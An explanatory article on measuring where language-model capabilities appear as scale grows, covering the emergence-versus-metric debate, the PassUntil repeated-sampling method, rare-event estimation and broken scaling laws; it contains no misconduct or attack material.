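# Testing models at closely spaced scales to find capability thresholds before release

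## What a capability transition is, and why the first evidence was disputed

A capability transition is a change from near-failure to clear success on a task over a narrow range of model scale. Scale refers loosely to an AI model's size, the amount of data it learns from, and the computation used to train it. Developers of large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, can forecast fairly well how much a bigger model will improve on average. They find it much harder to forecast which tasks the model will begin to manage, including a few, such as breaking into computer systems, that they want to know about before release.

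If a small model fails a test and a large one passes, the developer learns only that the ability appeared somewhere between the two sizes. Developers test at closely spaced scales to find out where it appeared and how abruptly. The best-known early examples of abrupt jumps come from papers published in 2020 and 2022. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the reported jumps came from how the models were scored, and anyone who claims to have found a transition still has to address that objection.

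### Scale, loss and scaling laws

Three quantities describe the scale of a language model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training tokens are the words and word-pieces it is trained on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The standard dense design takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs by this rule. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

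Parameter count, amount of training text and compute are each incomplete measures of scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher, but the two took about the same compute to train because Chinchilla used about four times as much text. Compute doesn't account for the training method, and a better method gets more out of the same number of operations. Developers therefore also use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to compare models trained with different methods.

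In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining loss is its average error at this on text held out from training. The error on a single token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. It is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $p = 0.9$. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or sometimes task performance, as a function of scale. A simple one is a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

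$$L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0$$

Researchers fit the constants $c$ and $\alpha$ to models they have already trained. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and extending it gives a forecast for a model nobody has trained yet. Wei and colleagues note that curves for loss have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one skill may barely affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving such tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 99%. The model has gone from failing at sums to mastering them, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes one account of why the total stays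 smooth. Models may learn many separate skills abruptly but at different times, because some skills come up in the data far more often than others. A smooth loss curve is consistent with that account, but also with every skill improving gradually.

### Where a transition lies and how wide it is

The transition point is the scale at which the success rate on the task reaches a stated level, such as 50%. The transition width is the factor by which scale must increase for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%. If a model family succeeds 10% of the time at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, 50% at 4 × 10²² and 90% at 8 × 10²², the transition point is 4 × 10²² FLOPs and the width is 4.

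To measure either number, researchers need several models that differ in scale and as little else as possible. A model ladder is a series of models trained by one recipe at increasing scales. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, so one run can supply many. The seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and data order. Runs that differ only in seed can end differently, so training only one model at each scale may give misleading results.

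A policy threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. People choose this level, so it can differ from the transition point. A company might require tighter security once a model completes 20% of a set of hacking exercises, although the transition point for those exercises, at 50%, lies at a larger scale. A policy threshold can also be set for a task where ability grows slowly and has no transition.

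The measured transition also shifts with elicitation, meaning the prompting, finetuning or tools that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest GPT-3 got 4.0% of four-digit additions right with no worked example in its prompt, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. The paper also contains the standard early example of a jump.

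### The first reports

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As models get larger, their scores on a test of such an ability stay close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance. Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

Their first example was arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 2,000 random problems of each type, with several worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. On three-digit addition, the model with 175 billion parameters scored 80.2%, while the next largest, with 13 billion, scored under 10%. The larger model had about 13 times as many parameters, so these two scores don't show that the change was sharp.

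| GPT-3 model (parameters) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Factor over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 2.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 1.9 |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 13.6 |

The model sizes are fairly closely spaced up to 13 billion parameters, but the next model is more than 13 times larger. Between those two sizes, three-digit addition went from mostly wrong to mostly right. Wei and colleagues put its emergence at 13 billion parameters, where the score first rose above the floor. By the 50% definition, the transition point is somewhere between the two sizes, and the data don't show exactly where.

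Other families had wider gaps. Gopher went from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, a 43-fold step in compute, and Chinchilla from 7.1 billion to 70 billion, a 66-fold step. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, the smaller model in each family scored close to chance and the larger scored far above it. A gradual improvement across the sizes in between would have produced the same scores.

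Wei and colleagues recognized that an ability can emerge at different scales in different models, a point that later retellings often omit. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM had used less compute. The researchers suggested that better data and differences in architecture might explain this. The transition point therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the task, and a developer who changes the recipe has to measure it again.

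Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of them by hand and labelled 67 as emergent. Of these, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and the other 42 only with PaLM. They admitted that "near-random" is partly a judgment. BIG-bench's creators instead calculated two scores for the shape of a performance curve. Breakthroughness is the total rise in performance across the sizes tested, divided by the typical (root-median-square) change from one size to the next, so it is high when most of the gain falls in very few steps. Linearity is high when performance climbs by similar amounts at each step.

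Both scores depend on which model sizes the testers had, since gradual improvement can look like a breakthrough if there is a wide gap between two sizes. Plotting ability against loss partly avoids this problem, because it puts models of different sizes on one axis. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), six breakthrough tasks improve steeply once perplexity (the exponential of the loss) falls below 8, while twelve linear tasks improve gradually. This regularity is useful, but finding the threshold of 8 required training models past it.

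### The objection: all-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered the simpler explanation that the models improve smoothly and the score makes this improvement look like a jump.

The argument starts from the power law above. If the loss on each token of an answer is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, then the probability of getting that token right is $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which rises gradually towards 1 as the model grows. Suppose the test requires all $L$ tokens of an answer to be correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about $p^L$. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent in practice, but found that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

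For an answer of ten tokens the numbers run as follows.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, exact-match accuracy rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The earlier rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.70, is larger but practically invisible on an exact-match graph. The middle column falls in a straight line throughout.

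Two further factors make the jump look sharper. The first is the test's resolution, the smallest difference in success probability it can detect. With $n$ questions, a score can only move in steps of $1/n$. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 should get 0.6% of ten-token answers right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more often than not. A reader of the graph will then conclude that the model cannot do the task. The second factor is having too few large models, as in the gap in the GPT-3 table.

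Multiple-choice grading has a threshold, so grades can jump even though the answers are short. If the probability that a model assigns to the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared distance between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the mechanism using a hidden score that grows as $a \log s + b$ with scale $s$. The benchmark records only whether this score exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, so the recorded result changes from 0 to 1 at one scale even though the hidden score grows smoothly.

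Schaeffer and colleagues then re-measured some of the published cases. They tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, as in the published results. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, with accuracy falling roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

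"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzed published BIG-bench results for models that could not be queried. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had marked by hand. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. The paper also produced jumps in small image models, where nobody had reported any, for instance by counting a network as successful only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

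### What the objection leaves open

The re-measurement is convincing evidence that small models which seemed to have no arithmetic ability had a little, and that it grew with model size. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because only four GPT-3 sizes were available to outsiders at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26, twice the gap in the original data, so a smooth line through the four points cannot rule out an abrupt change between them.

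The formula also doesn't fully explain why the transition is sharp. Exact-match success is $\exp(-L(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which reaches 10% when $L(N/c)^{\alpha}$ has fallen to 2.30 and 90% when it has fallen to 0.105. The ratio of those two numbers is about 22, so the transition width in parameters is $22^{1/|\alpha|}$, which does not depend on the answer length $L$. Longer answers push the transition towards larger models without making it narrower. A narrow transition needs a steep fall in the loss on the answer tokens. For GPT-3 to go from under 10% to 80.2% on three-digit addition over a 13.5-fold increase in parameters, $|\alpha|$ has to be at least 0.9, which means that the error on those tokens shrinks almost in inverse proportion to model size. Loss on general text falls far more slowly. All-or-nothing scoring therefore accounts for the long flat stretch, but it doesn't explain why the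 error on this task dropped so fast.

Wei and colleagues had made a similar point in words a year earlier. They knew that exact match could disguise steady progress, and on six BIG-bench tasks they had found that loss on the correct answers kept improving at sizes where accuracy was flat. But they wrote that partial credit does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above random. On three of the six tasks, they also saw an elbow in the loss itself at the scale where the error rate began to fall. Their argument that jumps on some tasks persisted under BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words, has held up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that BLEU and one version of ROUGE themselves fall steeply when the per-token error rises only slightly.

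Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim. Its limitations section states that language models may have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones look like products of the analysis. It also leaves open a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in which the scaling curve really has a break, a point where its slope changes. Each explanation could be true of different tasks. Barez and colleagues reviewed the later evidence and conclude that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics.

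Developers care about predicting when an ability will appear, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth measures after the large models existed. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, his reply to critics, Wei maintained that scaling curves from smaller models do not easily predict these abilities. Edit distance is reasonable to track, but a computer exploit with nine correct steps out of ten does not run, so the all-or-nothing score is what matters for such tasks. A smooth measure helps only if someone can use it on small models to predict where a larger model's all-or-nothing score will rise.

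### Four ways to sample more finely

The most direct remedy is to train models at more scales. Three extra models between GPT-3's 13- and 175-billion-parameter versions, at about 25, 48 and 91 billion parameters, would have divided the 13.5-fold step into four 1.9-fold steps and shown whether three-digit addition improved steadily or all at once. Developers rarely do this near the largest sizes because it takes so much compute. Trained on 300 billion tokens each, the three models together would have taken about 94% of the compute used for the 175-billion-parameter model.

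Training several models at each size with different random seeds separates the effect of size from luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that scaling plots usually rest on a single run per size. If half of all runs at some size learn a task, the point where such a plot jumps depends on chance, and another laboratory might find it at a different size. Repeated runs are needed to estimate the probability that a model of a given size acquires the ability.

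Checkpoints are far cheaper because the developer has already paid for the training and only has to store and test them. Testing them shows when in a run an ability appears, and whether it develops over a small part of the training or most of it. But a half-trained large model is not equivalent to a fully trained small one, so a transition point measured in training tokens does not convert directly into one measured in parameters. Barez and colleagues warn that if a little more training can bring a new capability, tests on an intermediate checkpoint give limited assurance about the final model's safety.

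The last remedy is to give the same models more attempts at each question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost always fail a single attempt, but about 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated sampling can therefore show success rates rising with size among small models that all score zero on an ordinary test.

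## Measuring success rates too small for ordinary tests: the PassUntil experiments

If a model with a true success rate of 0.001 makes one attempt at each of 100 problems, the chance that it scores zero is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. For a model with a success rate of 0.0001 the chance is 99%, and for one with a rate of 0.01 it is still 37%. The test cannot reliably distinguish these three models, although their success rates span a factor of 100.

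A developer needs roughly ten successes, or about 10,000 attempts, to measure a success rate of 0.001 to within about a third. Some of these attempts can use new questions, such as the extra arithmetic problems that Schaeffer and colleagues generated in 2023. Hand-written questions are harder to add, but a model can attempt each one many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used repeated attempts, in a method called PassUntil, to measure small success rates and forecast a larger model's performance from them.

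The PassUntil experiments began with a pilot on four small public models and two BIG-bench tasks. In Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an example of emergence, the model has to name the film that a string of emoji depicts. Date Understanding requires simple reasoning about dates. Both tasks are hard for such small models, but with up to 10,000 random samples per question, the models found the right answer to most questions at least once. They therefore had some chance of success on these questions, though the number of questions solved doesn't show how often they succeed on each one.

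### Sampling until an answer passes

PassUntil draws one answer at a time, checks it at once, and stops when $r$ answers have passed. If this takes $K$ samples, the estimated success rate is

$$\mathrm{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

If $r = 2$ and the second correct answer arrives on the 1,600th sample, the estimate is 0.00125. Easy questions finish after a few samples, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. With no limit on the number of samples $K$, sampling would eventually detect any success rate above zero, hence the term "infinite resolution". But Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 samples (10,000 for programming problems). A question with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 would go unsolved 37% of the time under the 100,000-sample limit.

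The formula is a maximum likelihood estimate. For a true rate $p$, the probability of needing exactly $K$ samples is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^{K-r}$, which is largest at $p = r/K$. However, the estimate is too high on average. With $r = 1$ and a true rate of 0.001, occasional early successes give very high estimates and raise the average of $1/K$ to about 0.007, seven times the true rate. With $r = 2$, the average is about twice the true rate. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes the bias for $r$ of 2 or more. It is unclear how much the bias affected the results. The rates that Hu and colleagues print for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they used a fixed number of attempts on those problems, and this would not cause the bias.

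### The task law

To turn small rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues needed a formula for how success grows with model size. They started, as Schaeffer and colleagues had, from the loss on each token of the correct answer. Suppose the loss on token $i$ falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$, with $\alpha_i$ now positive. The probability of producing the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities:

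$$\mathrm{PU}(N) \approx \prod_i \exp(-c_i N^{-\alpha_i}) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}), \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

The last step requires every token to share the same exponent $\alpha$. The derivation also assumes that one way of writing the answer accounts for nearly all the successes, and that a good enough model would get every token right with certainty. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

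$$\log(-\log \mathrm{PU}) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

Measurements at two model sizes determine the line, and measurements at additional sizes test it. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 tries. Each tenfold increase in size divides $-\log \mathrm{PU}$ by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16.

| Parameters | −log PU | log(−log PU) | Success rate | Expected score on 100 single attempts |
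|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 11.51 | 2.44 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 3.64 | 1.29 | 0.026 | 3 |
| 10 billion | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 100 billion | 0.36 | −1.01 | 0.69 | 69 |

Judging by the ordinary scores, the ability seems to appear between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The third column falls by 1.15 at every step. On this line, the transition point (50% success) is near 28 billion parameters. The transition is very wide, because going from 10% to 90% success takes a 480-fold increase in size.

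The small rates don't have to be very accurate. If a developer measured the first rate as 0.00002, double its true value, and drew the line through that point and the correct point at 1 billion parameters, the forecast for 10 billion would be 0.29 instead of 0.32. A measured rate of zero is much less useful, because its logarithm is undefined and the point can't be included in the fit.

### Forecasting the 2.4-billion-parameter model

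Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and text. Each series had seven sizes: 0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Except between the two smallest, neighboring sizes differ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, much closer than the 13-fold gap at the top of the GPT-3 family. The team fitted the law to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the performance of the largest.

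The experiments used three tasks. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and an answer passes only if it passes every unit test. The other two, Date Understanding (47 questions here) and Emoji Movie (41), came from the pilot.

Hu and colleagues made each forecast in two ways. In the simpler one, they averaged the success rate over all questions and fit one line. In the other, they fit a curve to each question and averaged the curves, since questions differ in difficulty and in how fast models improve on them. When the small models had too few successes on a question to fit a curve, the researchers extrapolated the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relation between the two on easier questions.

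| Task | Training data | Actual rate at 2.4 billion | Error, one line | Error, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.35% | +9% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error reported in the abstract is the smallest of the four and partly luck, since even 1,600 attempts at every HumanEval problem would probably leave the measured rate uncertain by several tenths of a percent. The other errors are still small for success rates this low. On the last two tasks, a model would most likely have scored zero in an ordinary test of 41 or 47 single attempts.

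But the forecast covered only a small increase in scale. The target model is 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and took about 2.5 times as much compute to train. Training the six smaller models took about 58% of the target's compute, so the experiment did not use a small amount of compute to predict a much larger system. None of the models reached 10% success on any of the three tasks. The experiment therefore shows that success rates can rise predictably below a transition, but it doesn't test whether the fitted line gives the right transition point.

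Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a closely related law over larger gaps in scale. They used checkpoints from eight models in the open Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and sampled up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 grade-school math problems. They aimed to forecast the success rates of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. Forecasts of success in one attempt or within 100 became reliable once the fit included a model with about 1% of the target's compute. Forecasts of success within 10,000 attempts required a model with about 3%. The remaining error at one attempt was about 10% of $-\log p$, so the forecast for a true rate of 2% could fall anywhere from 1.4% to 3%.

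Their formula also has a plateau. For a single attempt, the best fit adds a constant of about 2 to $-\log p$, which would keep success below about 14% however much compute went into training. The constant falls to zero by about 100 attempts. Hu and colleagues assumed the constant was zero, and their range of model sizes is too narrow to show whether single-attempt success levels off.

An average over few questions can also hide which questions the successes come from. On Emoji Movie, a success rate of 0.26% over 41 questions could come from a model solving one question 11% of the time and never solving the others. Success rates varied widely between HumanEval problems. On one, the rate rose from 0.4% at 0.03 billion parameters to 80% at 1.5 billion, while on another it was zero up to 0.2 billion and 0.8% at 1.5 billion.

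Success on the easier problem also rose unevenly, from 5% to 35% between 0.1 and 0.2 billion parameters, then barely changed between 0.2 and 0.5 billion. With 1,600 attempts per model, sampling error would be about one percentage point, so the unevenness comes from the models. More attempts would give a more precise success rate for a given model, but they can't show how another training run of the same size would have turned out.

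### Tasks that bend away from the line

Hu and colleagues then tried eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. They used 20 questions per task and up to 100,000 samples per question. On five tasks, $\log(-\log \mathrm{PU})$ fell faster and faster as models grew, rather than in a straight line. The other three tasks lacked usable points at the small end because the 0.03- or 0.1-billion-parameter models never succeeded.

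They proposed a definition of emergence based on this curve. If the curve is straight, the task follows the law. If it is convex, so its fall slows down, performance grows more slowly than the law predicts. If it is concave, so its fall speeds up, the task shows "accelerated emergence". Emoji Movie counts as emergent under Wei and colleagues' older definition but roughly follows the straight line. The new definition is more useful for forecasting because it identifies the tasks where a straight-line forecast would underestimate performance.

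A popular explanation of emergence is that hard tasks need several steps and a model has to get all of them right. Hu and colleagues proved that this bends the curve the other way. If each step follows the law with its own constants, then

$$\log(-\log \mathrm{PU}) = \log \sum_i c_i e^{-\alpha_i \log N}$$

which is convex in $\log N$ (or straight, if all the exponents are equal). The easy steps improve quickly at first, and the hardest step then limits progress. The proof depends on each step following the law. If one step improves faster than the law, the whole task can too. Nor does the proof affect the simpler point that multi-step tasks can look flat for a long time on an ordinary graph.

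They suggested instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms, or circuits, for the same task, and that the best one determines its success. Each circuit gives a straight line, and following whichever of two crossing lines is lower gives a concave curve.

Suppose the first circuit succeeds once in 100,000 tries at 0.1 billion parameters and improves with $\alpha = 0.25$. The second is far worse at that size, with $-\log \mathrm{PU} = 60$, but improves with $\alpha = 0.75$. The first circuit is better up to about 2.7 billion parameters, and every model up to that size lies exactly on its line. Extending that line predicts a success rate of 2.6% at 10 billion parameters and 13% at 100 billion, but the second circuit would raise those rates to 15% and 71%. In practice, no amount of sampling from models below 1 billion parameters would reveal the second circuit, because it succeeds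 there less than once in 40,000 tries while the first succeeds dozens of times as often.

The evidence for two circuits is thin. A two-circuit curve fitted the five tasks better than a line, but it has four adjustable constants to the line's two, and each fit used at most seven models. Hu and colleagues call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. They fitted these curves only after the fact and did not forecast any of the bending tasks.

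### Where the method stops working

PassUntil needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, which can hide small improvements. Models can also answer open-ended questions correctly by accident. Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the films had titles like *It*, which small models produced by chance about as often as large ones. They also removed three date questions whose answers a model could copy from the question.

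The method also needs automatic grading, since nobody can grade millions of answers by hand. Unit tests work well for code. Hu and colleagues suggest that a second model could judge other kinds of answer, but if it wrongly passed one answer in 1,000, success rates below that level would be unmeasurable.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a model needs 100,000 samples on average to produce one pass. This is practical for short answers from a small model. But if each attempt at a hacking exercise uses a million tokens, one pass would take an average of 100 billion tokens, twice as many as Hu and colleagues used to train their largest model.

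Whether a rare success counts as a capability depends on how the model is used. Someone who can easily check answers can have a model write a program 100,000 times and keep the version that works, but an intruder cannot retry that often if failed attempts set off alarms. A rare success may also reflect no skill at all, since random digits give the right five-digit sum about once in 90,000 tries. An isolated success rate is therefore weak evidence of ability, much weaker than a rate that climbs steadily with model size.

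### Getting by with fewer samples

Several teams have since looked for ways to estimate rare events with fewer attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used an average of between one and 100 attempts per problem to predict the share of problems a model would solve in up to 1,000 attempts each. This share depends on how success rates vary across problems as well as on their average. With an average success rate of 1%, 100 attempts per problem will solve about 63% of the problems if all have the same success rate, but only 1% if one problem in 100 is certain to be solved and the rest are impossible.

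The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts. It did badly, sometimes predicting that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems, partly because the points on the line all come from the same few samples and so aren't independent. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a distribution of difficulty across problems and gave the hardest problems more attempts. On math, programming and harmful-request benchmarks, their predictions came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

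Another approach makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models that refused a harmful request when asked once often complied at least once in 10,000 samples. They sampled answers from a version of the model altered to comply more often, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

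*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) left the model unaltered. Its method pauses the model partway through writing many answers, groups the unfinished answers by how promising they look, and copies those in promising groups that contain few answers. The answers in a group split its probability equally, so if a group holds 1% of the total and grows to 50 answers, each counts for 0.02%. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. Both methods estimate rates for a model that already exists, so a developer would still have to apply them to a series of model sizes to forecast a transition.

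### Forecasting rare behavior in wider use

A developer may also want to know what will happen when a model receives far more queries than it did in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability $p$ that each test query produces a given behavior and converted it to a score of $-\log(-\log p)$. Hu's vertical axis shows the same quantity with the sign reversed. Jones and Tong's straight line relates the score to the logarithm of the number of queries, and they fitted it to the ten highest scores.

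Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. Then $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 queries, so the forecast probability for the worst query is about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. When they sampled real answers, they needed at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries.

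The line can fail here for much the same reason as in the two-circuit example. If the test queries include none of a rare but dangerous kind, the line describes only the ordinary ones, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, looking for replies that begin with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. A better formula can't recover information missing from the test queries, so they fine-tuned the models to make the highest risk scores follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60.

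## How close to a transition the runs must be: four-digit addition and sparse parity

As the two-circuit example showed, sampling a small model more heavily cannot reveal a change in the scaling curve that has barely begun to affect that model. Finding such a change requires runs at larger scales. Experiments on two toy tasks, four-digit addition and sparse parity, tested how close to the change those runs must be.

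### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, described scaling curves as a series of power laws joined at breaks, where the slope on logarithmic axes changes. For a curve with $n$ breaks the formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

where $x$ is scale and $y$ is usually an error rate or a loss. With one break there are six constants to fit.

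| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$ | The level that $y$ approaches at unlimited scale |
| $b$ | The height of the curve |
| $c_0$ | The slope of the first segment (zero if small models only guess) |
| $c_1$ | The change in slope at the break |
| $d_1$ | The scale at which the break occurs |
| $f_1$ | The sharpness of the break: the smaller the number, the more abrupt the bend |

The sharpness matters most for early warning. The middle 80% of the slope's change occurs as scale grows by a factor of $81^{f_1}$, which is 1.6 for $f_1 = 0.1$ and 9 for $f_1 = 0.5$.

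In a hypothetical example of what a developer would measure, small models always fail the task, so the error starts at 100% and the first segment is flat. The slope changes by 5 at the break, and the error eventually falls to zero.

| Scale, relative to the break | Success rate, sharp break ($f_1 = 0.1$) | Success rate, gentle break ($f_1 = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000005% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.00005% | 14% |
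| 0.5 | 0.05% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 71% |
| 1 | 29% | 82% |
| 2 | 97% | 98% |

The transition width is 1.8 on the sharp curve and 5.9 on the gentle one. An ordinary test would detect the gentle rise at a tenth of the break's scale. On the sharp curve, a model at half the break's scale succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, and a model at a quarter of it about once in 2 million. Repeated sampling helps little here, because the developer must measure success rates 1,000 times smaller to detect the rise at half the scale.

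### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add four-digit numbers. It had one layer and roughly 200,000 parameters. As their measure of scale, they varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008, and they averaged each point on their curve over more than 1,000 seeds. The curve follows one power law up to about 415 examples and a steeper one after that.

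They then tried to predict results for the larger training sets from those for the smaller ones. The forecast was accurate only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the scale of the break. To see how much of this was due to noise, they replaced the measurements with exact values from the fitted curve, as if they had averaged over infinitely many seeds. The fit still needed points up to about 415. Perfect averaging would have let them stop at the break instead of well past it, but would not have given useful warning beforehand.

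This limit comes partly from numerical precision. In exact arithmetic, six perfect points anywhere on the curve would usually determine the six constants. But at a tenth of the break's scale, the sharp break in the table above changes the error by only one part in 20 billion. No set of training runs could measure a change that small, and ordinary curve-fitting software would probably fail to detect it too.

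Caballero and colleagues conclude that if a break is sharp enough, the fit needs points close to it, however many seeds went into each point. They also conclude that a fit can't predict another sharp break far above the largest run, even if it describes everything below that break perfectly. Points far below a sharp break often don't improve a forecast beyond it, so a developer can't make up for missing large runs by training more small ones. On some curves, though, the forecast worked with only one point past the last break, because the earlier points supplied the rest of the information.

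The factor of 1.7 comes from one task, one network and one kind of scale, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for a language model's training compute. The fit could predict the steep part of the curve only once that part had begun, and this is more likely than the factor to hold for language models. A developer can still use such a forecast to predict how good the ability will become.

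### Sparse parity, with two kinds of scale

Developers rarely change only one thing between a small model and a large one. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several dimensions of scale at once, such as model size, training steps and amount of data. With model size $N$ and training steps $T$, a break is no longer a single point. It can lie along a line on logarithmic axes:

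$$N^{p}\,T^{q} = d$$

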